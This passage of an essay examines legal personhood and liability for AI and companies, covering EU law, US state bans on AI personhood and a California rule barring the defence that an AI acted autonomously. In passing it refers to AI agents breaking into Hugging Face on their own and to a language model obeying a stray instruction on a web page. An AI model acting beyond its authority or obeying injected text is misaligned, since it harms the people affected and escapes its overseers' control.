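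List also reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that manufacturers wanted legal personhood for robots in order to escape responsibility themselves. List answers that incorporating a company doesn't absolve its directors of responsibility for what they do, and that the same could hold for machines. That is true of directors, but one of the main reasons for incorporating is to protect shareholders from the company's debts. If robots could be legal persons, a delivery firm could register each of its robots as one, with €10,000 in its account. If a robot then caused €500,000 of damage and nobody at the firm was at fault, the victim would get €10,000 unless the law required insurance or made the firm pay. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a separate legal person with no money, Moffatt could have won the case and received nothing.

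List would grant machines legal personhood only if it served those who matter for their own sake, such as human beings and perhaps other animals. He calls rights granted for this reason derivative. A university, for example, has the right to own buildings because it couldn't teach without them, and this doesn't depend on the university having feelings. In his view, rights that a thing has for its own sake require at least the potential for conscious experience, and he finds no sign of that potential in companies or in the computers of 2021.

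The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Commission also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. That leaves the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective program as a carmaker is for defective brakes. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. But the directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't have helped a passenger who had only paid too much.

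Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 with a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded much the same things from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, managing companies and marrying.

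The part about managing companies addresses a real possibility. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must do whatever a certain program decides, and then leave the company. The program would run the company, which is a legal person, without being one itself. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, because many states dissolve a company that has no members.

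California's legislators took a different approach, in a law that came into force on 1 January 2026 and doesn't address personhood. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable. If a court applied this law to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI couldn't escape a claim merely by pointing out that its agents had acted on their own.

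### Two reasons for treating a thing as an agent

Legislators and judges may treat something as an agent because it can act, or because treating it as one settles who pays. Both reasons often apply, but either can apply without the other. A shell company may consist of a registration number and a bank account, with no staff, plans or decisions. It meets none of List and Pettit's conditions, yet it is as much a legal person as Air Canada. A criminal gang may meet all of them and have no legal personality. In American maritime law, someone with a claim over a collision can sue the ship itself. Nobody thinks the ship acted, but a court can seize and sell it when the owner is abroad.

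| Example | Can the thing act? | Does it settle who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter by a company | Yes, and this is the main reason for the law | Yes, the company pays the fine |
| A shell company | No | Yes, its own assets and nothing more |
| Electronic agents | Only in that they complete deals unsupervised | Yes, the user is bound |
| Air Canada's chatbot | The tribunal didn't need to decide | Yes, the airline pays |
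| Electronic persons | Supporters assumed that robots could | Yes, and this was the main purpose |
| State bans on AI personhood | They don't say | Only by ensuring that it isn't the AI |

Only the manslaughter law is good evidence that legislators think a nonhuman thing can do something that no person did. The legal examples involving machines mostly concern payment, and they would make just as much sense if no machine had ever acted. Nor are the refusals good evidence that machines can't act. Idaho has in effect denied legal personhood to bees, but bees still act when they look for flowers.

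Electronic agents are a partial exception. Legislators needed a rule for programs that form contracts at night only because the programs can respond to an offer. But a vending machine also forms contracts, and it can respond to a coin.

### The five questions

A company would usually behave differently if its acts had different effects. If a new loaf doesn't sell, for example, a bakery chain stops baking it. A manager may decide this after looking at the figures, or the chain may have a rule to drop anything that loses money for a month.

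It is harder to say whether anything is good or bad for the company. Bankruptcy is bad for its owners, staff and creditors. But suppose two sisters own a profitable bakery, pay everybody what they owe, find their employees better jobs and close it to retire. The company no longer exists, and it is hard to see why anybody should feel sorry for it. Like the bacterium, the company replaced its own parts, by hiring people and repairing ovens. If self-production were enough to make things good or bad for something, closing the bakery would harm the company. List's requirement of consciousness gives the more believable answer that it would not.

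A company's goals come from its founders, its owners and the law, and sometimes from its own procedures. The three employees, for example, could end up pursuing a safety measure that none of them wanted to pay for. The company would then have a goal that nobody else has, like the program that ran past the coin, but people could look up the votes to see how the company's goal arose.

A company can find new means to its ends. It can use any method that its staff can think of, as well as methods that no one person could fully understand, because it can combine the knowledge of many people. For example, a company can build an aeroplane even though no single employee may know how to make every part.

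*Can it revise its ends?* The American charity March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine became available in 1955, its work was nearly done and it could have closed. Instead, it took up birth defects in 1958. It had a reason for the change and could have rejected other proposals. That couldn't be shown of the language model that obeyed a stray instruction on a web page. The charity passes this test more clearly than any of the machines, but people decided what its new purpose should be.
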